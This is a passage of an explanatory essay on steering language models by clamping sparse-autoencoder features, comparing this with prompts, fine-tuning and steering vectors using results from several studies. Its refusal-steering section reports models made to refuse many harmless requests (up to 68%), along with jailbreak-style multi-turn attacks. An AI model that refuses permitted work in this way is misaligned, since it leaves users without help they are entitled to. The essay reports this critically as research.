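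h′ = h + (c − z)·d

Clamping a feature to a value c is ordinary steering with a strength of c − z, where z is the feature's current value on each token. The strength is zero where the feature already equals c and rises to c where the feature is inactive, so clamping to a high value changes the activations most on text least related to the feature.

To illustrate how large the push can be, suppose the activation at a token has length 50, the feature is inactive there, the highest value it reached in a large sample of text is 6, and d is at right angles to h. Most models rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer uses it, so a long push shrinks everything else in the activation.

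| Feature clamped to | Push | Push as a share of the activation | New length | Size of the old content after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its maximum | 6 | 12% | 50.4 | 99% |
| 5 times its maximum | 30 | 60% | 58.3 | 86% |
| 10 times its maximum | 60 | 120% | 78.1 | 64% |

At ten times the feature's maximum, the added vector is longer than the activation it is added to. The later layers then receive an input unlike any in training, in which the rest of the text has about a third less influence than before.

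### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known example of clamping a feature comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024. According to UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), the researchers extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and clamped some of them to artificially high or low values. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. With this feature clamped to ten times its maximum, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and claimed to be the bridge when asked about its physical form. Anthropic let the public chat with this version for a day under the name Golden Gate Claude.

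*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) includes a milder example from the same work. Setting a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum changed the model's advice on getting to a nearby grocery store from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

These demonstrations showed that a dictionary feature can have a strong effect that fits its name. They also showed poor isolation, since the bridge came up even when the user wanted help with something unrelated, such as buying milk. A few striking cases are also weak evidence about how the typical feature behaves.

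### Twenty-nine features for social bias

Five months later, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tried to measure the effects systematically in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They picked 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, and added a multiple of each feature's direction to the residual stream. They varied this multiple, which they call the steering factor, from −20 to 20.

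When a feature was set between −5 and 5, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed close to normal, but outside that range it fell sharply. To the researchers' surprise, the range was the same for all 29 features. Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature could pass this test because it hardly affects the model. The range is best read as a limit on how far a user can turn these knobs, and each knob's effect within that range needs to be tested separately.

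Durmus and colleagues measured those effects with BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model gives stereotyped answers. As they turned up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, the gender bias score rose by 10%. The label had the right subject, but many users would expect turning the feature up to reduce bias. The age bias score rose even more, by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age.

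Political features had larger effects. A "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a "Left-wing political ideologies" feature reduced it by 47%. Both results fit the labels. But the pro-life feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

The official would probably be most interested in a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance". At a factor of 5, it lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy on the questions. This is one of the better results for a broad, abstract knob, but the test used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show that the feature would make a briefing more even-handed about its options.

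The researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples per question, which makes small effects hard to detect. They also steered the model while it processed the question, not just while it wrote the answer, so some of the unexpected effects may come from changing how the model interpreted the question.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, concluded that dictionary features can help identify when a model relies on a patient's race in a problematic way. But steering with the features to reduce that bias was of marginal use on realistic clinical tasks.

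### A refusal knob and its cost

A user might accept side effects if the main effect is valuable enough, such as preventing a model from helping with crimes. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues looked for a feature that would make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse dangerous requests more often.

The researchers looked for features that control refusal by starting from the model's behaviour and ignoring feature labels. They asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails, and it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers clamped these candidates to high values and counted refusals on a sample of 250 other requests. Feature 22,373 increased refusals the most consistently.

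| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Both rows of requests come from WildGuard, a collection that includes prompts written to trick a model. Turning the feature to the higher setting also lowered the average success rate of attacks that build up over several conversation turns, from 55.9% to 32.6%.

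The effect is large, and "refusal" would be a fair name for the feature. But the user presumably wants the model to refuse only harmful requests. Without steering, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and other requests was 52 percentage points. It was 50 points with the feature at 10 and 28 points with the feature at 12. Turning up the feature made the model refuse more requests of both kinds but did not make it better at telling them apart.

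The loss of accuracy is stranger, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the steered model refusing an exam question. It gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it picked option C much more often than the others. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so at the higher setting the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

To check whether the drop in accuracy was specific to refusal, the researchers clamped a feature that makes the model write about Western philosophy. This could lower accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature did. One answer included the claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.8% to 80.0% but also lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

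O'Brien and colleagues don't know what causes this damage. Judging by the clamping formula, it may occur because a refusal feature is normally inactive on a mathematics problem, so clamping applies the full push at every token. Their choice of the sixth layer may also matter, since Ronge and colleagues found that steering another model in its early layers tends to make the output chaotic.

Steering only when there is a reason to can limit the damage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest screening prompts with a separate classifier and turning up the refusal feature only when the classifier is unsure. This would keep steering from affecting the answer to the mathematics problem, but it would be less useful to the writer, who wants his chosen feature turned up for the whole draft.

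### Coffee, coffins and tennis

The researchers in the refusal study chose their feature for its effect. Ronge and colleagues tested how well it works to choose features by label, as people do when they search a public dictionary. They used ready-made SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE had about 33,000 features, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

Some features had effects that matched their labels. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. It continued with coffee when a layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was turned up by 2. Turning the same feature down by 2 removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. More abstract features also worked. One labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" made the model write a melancholy story about the best thing that ever happened to it.

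Other labels were misleading. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" is active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature also affected "morals" and "morsel".

Two other features, in layers 6 and 19, have exactly the same label as the "coff" feature, and all three steer differently. Layer 18 alone has five features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words to fit each label and found that the features did not respond most strongly to the words chosen for their own labels. The labels are therefore little help in choosing among the five features, and a user would have to try all five.

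Some features also matched their names only at certain strengths. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, not a pigeon, at every reported strength.

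Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that these cases are examples, not failure rates. The reported outputs also come from a single random seed. A knob that raised the probability of "tennis" from 5% to 20% would still produce another sport four times out of five, and any small push can change which word the model outputs. The soccer result may therefore be compatible with a working knob. The coffin case is harder to dismiss, because the feature's activations and its effect on the text both suggest that it represents the letters.

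### Personality traits

Coffee is easy to recognise in a text, but the official's concept is more like a disposition, so personality traits are a closer test. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features that control the "Big Five" personality traits in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model.

For each trait, the researchers had another model write 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, such as a boss who needs a project by the end of the day, but the reactions come from people with opposite traits. The researchers kept the features that were active much more often in one set of sentences than in the other, steered with them, and checked whether the model's answers to open questions changed as expected. Finally, they picked one feature per trait and gave the model a personality questionnaire. The scores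 are the share of valid answers that were typical of someone high in the trait.

| Trait | Turned down (−5) | No steering | Turned up (+5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
| Extraversion | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Neuroticism | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
| Openness | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

All five features raised the score when turned up and lowered it when turned down, which a single neuron pole may not do. Turning up the extraversion and neuroticism features had a strong effect, while the openness feature barely worked. The model still gave valid answers to at least 94% of the questions, so the steering did not make it incoherent.

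A steering factor of 5 in this study means five times the feature's maximum activation. O'Brien and colleagues used activation values of 10 and 12, while Ronge and colleagues multiplied the feature's direction by a coefficient. The settings in the three studies are therefore not comparable.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the steered model on a range of social skills. Turning up extraversion raised its score for expressive skill from 44.7% to 52.1%, but lowered its score for ethical competence from 46.5% to 35.7% and for goal regulation from 38.9% to 28.9%. Such shifts broadly resemble what psychologists have found in people, a resemblance the researchers call functional faithfulness and regard as evidence that the features are real.

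The match is looser than that name suggests. They describe the agreeableness feature as improving anger management, but turning it up left the score at 51.5%, the same as without steering. Turning it down lowered the score to 29.4%. A side effect can also be unexpected even if it makes psychological sense. A company that wanted a more outgoing assistant would not expect its ethical judgement to get worse.

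Many chosen features, including some for abstract traits, do what their names say when turned. They are much less good at changing only what they name. Durmus et al., O'Brien et al. and Zhang et al. each measured something that the label did not mention and found that it had changed.

### Why a feature can detect without producing

The personality study also shows that a feature that recognises a concept often fails to control it. Zhang and colleagues had three psychologists judge the steered answers for 723 candidate features, and the psychologists accepted 138, or 19%. A language model that judged the same candidates accepted 286, and the psychologists also accepted 103 of those.

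One rejected feature, in layer 23, was active on 88.4% of the conscientious reactions and 9.6% of the careless ones, so it would be good for detecting conscientiousness. But when it was steered from −5 to +5, the model kept giving nearly the same answer about staying "calm and focused" and analysing the situation carefully. The feature that did change how conscientious the answers were was active mainly on full stops. A label based on its activating texts might well have been "the end of a sentence", and nobody looking for a way to control conscientiousness would have chosen it.

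A feature can respond to one concept and promote another, as with the feature for business competition that promoted the concept of war. Pushing along a feature's direction changes the text only if later layers respond to that direction or the push directly raises the scores of particular words. If other features carry the same information, changing one of them makes little difference. Later layers may also use the information for something unexpected. For example, a feature that is active on descriptions of risk might help the model predict that a paragraph on safeguards comes next, in which case turning it up would give the official more reassurance.

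Durmus and colleagues had drawn the same lesson from the bias study, where they had chosen features by what activated them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov turned it into a method in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). Like VocabProj, they start from the words that a feature's direction promotes most, and they then give each feature two scores. The input score measures how well these words match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the text the model writes when the feature is turned up. In the Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

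Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, proposed another filter, which needs no label at all. It measures how much turning up a feature changes the model's confidence in its k most probable next tokens:

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k) / k

For example, if k is 2 and the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, C is 0.95. If turning up the feature changes the top two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, C rises by 0.60 to 1.55. Features that cause large changes in either direction pass the filter.

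To compare the filters, they scored the steered text by the harmonic mean of its ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, much as *From Stories to Features* did, but on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| all sampled features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

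Either filter makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues report that their filter beats the output score by 52.5% on average. The averages in the table imply smaller gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, perhaps because the 52.5% figure averages over individual SAEs. They also tried several groups of features and kept whichever steered best for each SAE, which may inflate the result.

Even the best score is 0.399 out of 2. The filters raise the average by discarding weak features, without improving the rest. A filter can help the writer choose if he finds eight features for formality, but if the official finds only one for weighing risks and it fails the filter, she has no other to use.

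### Do clearer dictionaries steer better?

Wang and colleagues used 90 SAEs to test whether a user could avoid these problems by choosing a dictionary whose labels score well. They trained 30 for each of the three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, all with about 16,000 entries. For each SAE, they measured how well the labels predicted its features' activations and how well 100 of its features steered the model.

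They then checked, for all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, whether the one with the better labels also steered better. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is roughly the share of pairs where this is true minus the share where it is false. It was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

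Good label scores are therefore a weak reason to prefer a dictionary. The link was clearest for the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54) and disappeared in those with several hundred active features per token.

Wang and colleagues also report that the link vanishes once they select features with their filter, and they suggest that interpretability may be irrelevant or even harmful for the best steering features. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because the second correlation, of −0.07, is between label scores and the percentage improvement from filtering. A dictionary that steered badly before filtering has more room for a large percentage improvement, so this correlation could be near zero even if the dictionaries with better labels still steered better afterwards. The study also compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether a user should trust the better-labelled of two features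 in the same dictionary.

### Straight pushes and curved concepts

Even a well-chosen feature pushes in a straight line, which is a problem if the model represents the concept as a curve. Days of the week are the simplest case. Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, with Wednesday at (1, 0). Saturday is three steps further round, at (−0.90, 0.43). A user who wants to change Wednesday to Saturday turns up the Saturday direction:

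h′ = (1, 0) + a·(−0.90, 0.43)

| Strength a | New activation | Where it points | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0.43) | halfway between Thursday and Friday | 0.45 |
| 2 | (−0.80, 0.87) | between Friday and Saturday | 1.18 |
| 3 | (−1.70, 1.30) | 12 degrees short of Saturday | 2.14 |

At a strength of 1, the activation is in the wrong place and at less than half its original distance from the centre, so the day is less distinct. Higher strengths bring the angle closer to Saturday but push the activation far outside the circle where the model's own activations lie, and no strength gives exactly Saturday. The model might well write "Friday" as the strength increases, much as the tennis knob produced soccer, although nobody has shown that sports lie on a curve.

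The remedy is to move along the curve, which for a circle means rotating the activation by 154 degrees and keeping its length. The direction of the push then depends on the activation's current position, so no single d works for every position. Bhalla and colleagues had an easier case because they moved activations only from Wednesday to Thursday, and a straight line between neighbouring days strays from the circle by no more than 10% of its radius. The official would need a longer, harder move to go from "negligible risk" to "serious risk" on a curved scale.

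If the dictionary has a clean feature for every day, clamping can also change Wednesday to Saturday. The user sets the Wednesday feature to 0 and the Saturday feature to 1, and together these changes move the activation from (1, 0) to exactly (−0.90, 0.43).

### Turning two knobs at once

That solution needs two knobs, and there is much less evidence about steering with pairs of features than with single features. Arad and colleagues steered with one feature at a time and say that understanding how several features combine or interfere is an open challenge.

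At the point of the push, the arithmetic is simple. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of r, adding a₁ of the first and a₂ of the second changes the readings by

first reading: a₁ + r·a₂

second reading: r·a₁ + a₂

Suppose formality and politeness overlap with r = 0.5, and a writer wants to lower formality by 2 without changing politeness. Turning down formality alone by 2 would also lower politeness by 1. To prevent this, he can set a₁ = −2.67 for formality and a₂ = 1.33 for politeness. The formality reading then changes by −2.67 + 0.67 = −2, and the politeness reading by −1.33 + 1.33 = 0. A control panel could do this calculation for him.

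This corrects the readings only where the pushes are applied, and later layers may respond to the two pushes together in a way that neither causes alone. Two pushes of length 30 at right angles also combine into a push of length about 42, so two settings that are safe separately may be too strong together.

A more promising use of several features is to recombine a concept that the dictionary has split. The 2026 paper *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* compares candidate features with a probing direction, which researchers fit to separate examples with and without a behaviour. It found that features similar to that direction tend to steer about equally well, and that the usual method of choosing features with the highest activation statistics misses some good ones. Adding these similar features should therefore help. The writer could then have one slider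 that moves the features for stiff apologies, legal boilerplate and official letters together. He would still have to test the combination on his own drafts, because features that work well separately may not work well together.

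## Do feature knobs work better than prompts, fine-tuning or steering vectors?

Before he combines features into a slider, the writer should ask whether he needs a feature dictionary. He could type "make this less formal" into the prompt. Someone could fine-tune the model for him, changing its weights by training it further on informal texts. Or he could compute a direction from a set of formal and informal texts.

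### Subtracting two averages

The simplest steering vector is a difference of averages:

d = (average h over texts with the concept) − (average h over texts without it)

Suppose the stream holds only two numbers, the first tracking formality and the second tracking how legal the subject is. Three contracts have activations (3, 2), (2, 3) and (4, 1), which average (3, 2). Three casual chats about football have activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1), which average (1, 0). The difference between the averages is d = (2, 2), so a knob made from these texts would change legal content as much as formality. If the casual texts had been messages between lawyers, averaging (1, 2), the difference would have been (2, 0) and the knob would have changed only formality.

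The vector therefore contains everything that differs on average between the two sets, whether or not anyone meant to include it.

Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A person supplies the trait's name and a short description. A language model then writes instructions that bring out the trait, instructions that suppress it, and questions to ask with each set of instructions. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers.

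### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts, fine-tuning, steering vectors and dictionary features on the same 500 concepts. It used the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and steered each model at two layers. The concepts were labels of dictionary features on Neuronpedia, which gave the dictionaries one advantage because every concept already had a matching feature.

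For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model produced 72 ordinary answers. The researchers computed the steering vectors from these examples and fine-tuned on the answers that included the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to put in front of the user's request. For the dictionary method, the researchers used existing features.

Each method then had to work the concept into answers to ordinary requests, ten per concept. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is again the harmonic mean of the three:

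score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

A fluent, relevant answer that only partly includes the concept gets 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths, using half of the requests to choose the best one and the other half to score it. The scores below are averages over the two layers.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
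| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns an edit to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and produce the concept) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Dictionary feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting was about four times as good as steering with a dictionary feature on the smaller model and more than six times as good on the larger one. The larger model followed prompts much better but was no easier to steer. If that pattern has continued, the gap is probably wider on today's models.

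The difference of averages beat the dictionary feature on only about 60% of concepts. ReFT-r1 also pushes along a single direction but scores more than twice as high as either. Steering along a single direction can evidently work much better than it usually does with averages or dictionaries.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept, scoring it by the chance that it rates a text with the concept above a text without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The difference of averages scored 0.94, slightly better than asking a language model (0.93), while the dictionary feature scored 0.70. When the researchers ignored the features' labels and picked the feature that best separated the training examples, the score rose to 0.92, but steering did not improve. This fits the earlier finding that a feature can detect a concept without producing it. The detection test was fairly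 easy, though, since a method that only counted words scored 0.91.

### What the score leaves out

AxBench measures how well a method gets a single concept into an answer of at most 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. It doesn't test adding a *slight* amount of a concept or removing one. Side effects lower the score only if they make the answer less fluent or less relevant.

The writer wants a three-page letter to be a little less formal but just as polite, and AxBench tests hardly any of that. Prompts are also known to be poor at controlling degree, as Chang and colleagues found when they asked for "slightly" and "much" more of a quality. So the AxBench result is strong evidence that prompts are better at introducing a topic, but much weaker evidence that they are better at the finer control people want from knobs.

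Chat models are trained extensively to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage in this comparison that some researchers consider unfair. A writer who wants the method that works has no reason to care, because the model he uses already has that training.

### A rerun with better labels

Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels were partly to blame for the dictionary's scores, since many labels on Neuronpedia describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs?* by labelling features of Gemma 2 9B with tags from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with terms such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a feature that was active on a larger share of the tokens in posts with the tag than in other posts. They filtered out features with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches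 in each forum.

With these labels, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. If we count only the points for including the concept, these features scored almost as well as prompts. A random sample of features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as before.

This is good evidence that many dictionary features steer well once someone knows what they are for. The comparison with LoRA is less reliable because the LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on those concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier. Fifty matches per forum is also a small selection from a dictionary of about 131,000 entries. The method could help the official only if her concept were among the matches, and "baseball" is much easier to match than "gives due weight to risks".

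Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend features for everyday use. They describe steering as "controlled" damage to the model and see its value mainly in research, where successfully steering with a feature helps confirm that its label is right. Their experiments used a 2024 model, so they don't show whether better labels would narrow the gap on a newer one.

### Learning a better direction from the same kind of examples

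ReFT-r1 shows that labelled examples contain more than their averages reveal. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, extract more from them with an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine. For each layer, they train a predictor f that estimates from an activation whether the prompt contains the concept. They then compute the gradient ∇f at each example, which measures how the estimate would change if each number in the activation rose slightly, and average the products:

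M = average of ∇f ∇fᵀ

The top eigenvector of M is the direction that affects the estimate most. The method retrains the predictor with more weight on such directions and repeats the process a few times. The final direction is the steering vector for that layer.

The gradient appears twice in M, so its sign cancels out, and M alone doesn't show which way along the direction means "more". *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the method that chooses the sign giving higher readings to prompts with the concept.

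Beaglehole and colleagues add a vector at every layer for every token. They report that 64 labelled prompts can be enough for one concept. They steered models towards Shakespearean English, particular programming languages and different science subjects. A later version, published in *Science* in 2026, covers 512 concepts.

Two of their results are relevant to what AxBench leaves out. They trained vectors on graded labels and used them to steer product reviews, which have a numerical rating. They also combined concepts by adding their vectors, although some earlier researchers had reported that combinations failed. Both methods could help the writer, who wants a certain degree of formality and may also want brevity. But he would still need to know how closely the text follows each setting, which he can't infer from a successful combination.

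The method also works well for detection. On HaluEval, a test for false statements in answers, predictors trained on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B were right 93.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o when prompted. The comparison favours the predictors, which were trained on about 12,000 labelled examples from the same dataset. Still, it shows that a small model's activations can contain information that is hard to get by prompting a larger one.

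### Aiming a push with a dictionary

A dictionary can be useful even to someone who never turns up one of its features. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used one to measure what a push does. They generated many short texts with and without the push, ran both sets through an SAE's encoder and subtracted the averages:

y = (average z over steered texts) − (average z over unsteered texts)

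The result, y, is a list with one number for each dictionary feature. For example, one feature of Gemma 2 2B is active on the names of months, but turning it up makes the model write years, and y shows increases in features for the digits of a year. This happens because the feature is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

However, the list is not entirely readable. The feature with the largest increase, more than three times the next largest, has no clear meaning and is active on 45% of tokens.

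Chalnev and colleagues then measured the effects of 50,000 different pushes and fitted a formula that predicts y from the steering vector x:

ŷ = xM + b

Here M is a table of fitted numbers, and b is the part of the effect that is the same for every push. To target a feature, the method, called SAE-TS, takes the direction that the formula links most strongly to that feature and subtracts the direction linked to b. The result can differ from the feature's own direction in the dictionary.

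SAE-TS was tested on nine topics by having the model continue "I think" for 32 tokens. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each text fitted the topic and how coherent it was, and the product of the two ratings gave a score from 0 to 1. SAE-TS scored best on seven topics. On London, it scored 0.58, while steering with the ordinary feature and steering with the difference of averages both scored about 0.01.

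One feature is often too narrow for a concept, so *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targets several. Its method, FGAA, also subtracts one set of examples' average from the other's, but it averages the dictionary activations z instead of h. It then drops features that are active very often, keeps the ones that differ most between the two sets, and uses the formula from Chalnev and colleagues to find a push that produces this combination.

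| Average score over nine topics | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary feature | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Difference of averages | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| SAE-TS | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| FGAA | 0.47 | 0.40 |

A dictionary therefore seems to help more with choosing the direction of a steering vector than with providing the vector itself. But FGAA was best on only four of the nine topics on the larger model, compared with eight on the smaller one. Neither study compared its vectors with a prompt, and writing a 33-token text about weddings is even easier than the tasks in AxBench. The method in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) also builds its steering direction from a few features that are more active in texts showing the desired behaviour than in neutral ones.

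### Choosing features by results

*CorrSteer* (2025) describes a method that starts from a way of scoring answers rather than a named concept. It finds features whose activations during generation correlate with success. It then adds one feature per layer, at the strength that feature typically had in successful answers.

On the MMLU exam, this steering raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B from 52.2% to 55.5%, close to the 55.8% that fine-tuning achieved. Steering changed 879 answers, of which 21% (about 185) became wrong, whereas fine-tuning changed 2,724, of which 41% (about 1,120) became wrong.

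The effect was less isolated in a test of refusals. At the standard strength, the model refused 60% of harmful requests, up from 46%, but it also refused 22% of harmless ones, up from 2%. As in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, much of the effect was a general increase in refusals.

In *Control Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR), Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) go further and choose a feature separately for each token. A small network takes the current activation as input and picks one of about 16,000 dictionary features to turn up. They train this network with a reward, such as a point for each correct answer. The method turns up only one feature at a time, so it can log which feature it used at each token.

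The improvement in accuracy comes mostly from answering in the required format. On MMLU, the method raised Gemma 2 2B's score by 3.3 percentage points, but the unsteered model had often lost points by not answering with a letter from A to D. When the researchers forced the unsteered model to give a letter, it scored 55.19%, close to the 55.55% it scored with steering. This also casts some doubt on the gain in *CorrSteer*, which used the same model and exam and reached almost the same score. The *CorrSteer* page attributes 89% of that gain to features whose labels concern meaning rather than format, but a feature's label is weak evidence of how it affects answers.

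The log is the more valuable result because it lets researchers find branch points, where the text so far is identical and the choice of feature determines whether the model goes on to a right or a wrong answer. Steering at several layers instead of one raised the score on a safety test from 49% to 87%, but made it harder to attribute the result to any feature. Both scores may be inflated because the classifier that supplied the reward also graded the test.

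### Steering what the model looks for

All of these methods push the residual stream. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, instead change the queries, lists of numbers in the attention part of a layer that determine which tokens it takes information from. They trained SAEs on these queries and averaged the resulting codes over examples of each target style, which gives every style k a centre c_k. To steer towards a style T, they move the current code z in small steps that increase

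P(T) = exp(−‖z − c_T‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − c_k‖²)

The sum runs over all the styles, so each step brings z closer to the target style's centre relative to the other styles' centres. The change to z depends on where z starts, unlike a steering vector, which is the same for every text.

In one test, the models had to find a path through a grid that was as short as possible, as far as possible from walls ("safe"), or as long as possible. These are the success rates for Qwen3-4B:

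| Method | Short | Safe | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 29.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Difference of averages | 53.9% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Small steps, without a dictionary | 54.0% | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| Small steps, with a dictionary | 55.5% | 15.2% | 8.4% |

Steering beat prompting here, but the prompt contained only worked examples, and the model was small and already fine-tuned on such grids. The dictionary added little, since the same steps worked almost as well without it. The dictionary helped more clearly in a test closer to the official's problem, where Phi-3 Mini had to give feedback on code at one of six levels of thinking, from remembering facts to creating something new. GPT-4o classified the feedback as being at the intended level 25.4% of the time with a dictionary and 21.1% without one. Guessing would give 16.7%, so even the best of these knobs usually produced feedback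 at the wrong level.

### Better control or a better view?

Wu and colleagues conclude that steering still performs far worse than prompting and fine-tuning, and that when the concept is known in advance, a direction learned from labelled examples works better than a dictionary feature and requires fewer resources. The evidence supports both conclusions. Better labels and targeting have made dictionary features more competitive with other steering methods, but not with a good prompt.

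Supporters of dictionaries can accept this and still find them useful. Nobody could tell from the numbers in d, a difference of averages, that a formality vector also contains contract law. A dictionary can expose such hidden contents, as it did for the feature that turned months into years. But the *CorrSteer* page goes too far in claiming that readers can trace every steering decision to specific, readable features. Cho and colleagues found that feature labels alone were little use for predicting what steering would do, and a dictionary cannot show a change in a concept it lacks.

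The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a person can steer with one method and check the result with another. The writer could use a prompt to make his letter less formal, then compare the dictionary activations of the old and new versions to see whether anything about politeness had changed. He can calculate y whether or not the change came from a steering vector.

How much a user who isn't a researcher would understand is a separate matter from how well each method works.

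| Method | What the user can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the instruction | which part of a long prompt had which effect |
| Fine-tuning | the training examples | what else changed in the model |
| Steering vector | two sets of examples and a strength | differences between the sets that nobody noticed |
| Dictionary feature | a label and a strength | whether the label describes the effect |
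| Vector aimed or checked with a dictionary | a list of features that rose or fell | changes in concepts that the dictionary lacks |
| One feature per token | a log of every choice | how hundreds of choices add up to an answer |

The official may find a steering vector easier to understand than a named feature. She can't judge whether entry 4,112 stands for giving due weight to risks. But she could read the examples used to build a steering vector, twenty briefings that give risks due weight and twenty that don't, and decide whether they differ in the way she means. If the good ones were also much longer, she would have found a side effect, longer briefings, before anyone used the vector.

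## Can knobs be built from concepts that people choose in advance?

Besides deriving a direction from the official's forty briefings, a researcher could use them to train a dictionary with one entry reserved for "gives due weight to risks". This reserved entry is called a concept slot. Ordinary dictionary features are named after they are learned, but a slot is named before training, which then has to fill it with the right content. The user no longer has to search for an entry or wonder whether the dictionary has one, but somebody has to choose the concepts and label examples of them.

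### A layer of named concepts

The idea comes from image recognition. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described concept bottleneck models, which have to pass every prediction through a layer of named concepts. One of their tasks was grading arthritis in knee X-rays. The first half of the model turns an image x into a list c, with one number for each finding that a radiologist would name, such as bone spurs. The second half computes the grade y from those numbers alone:

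x → c → y

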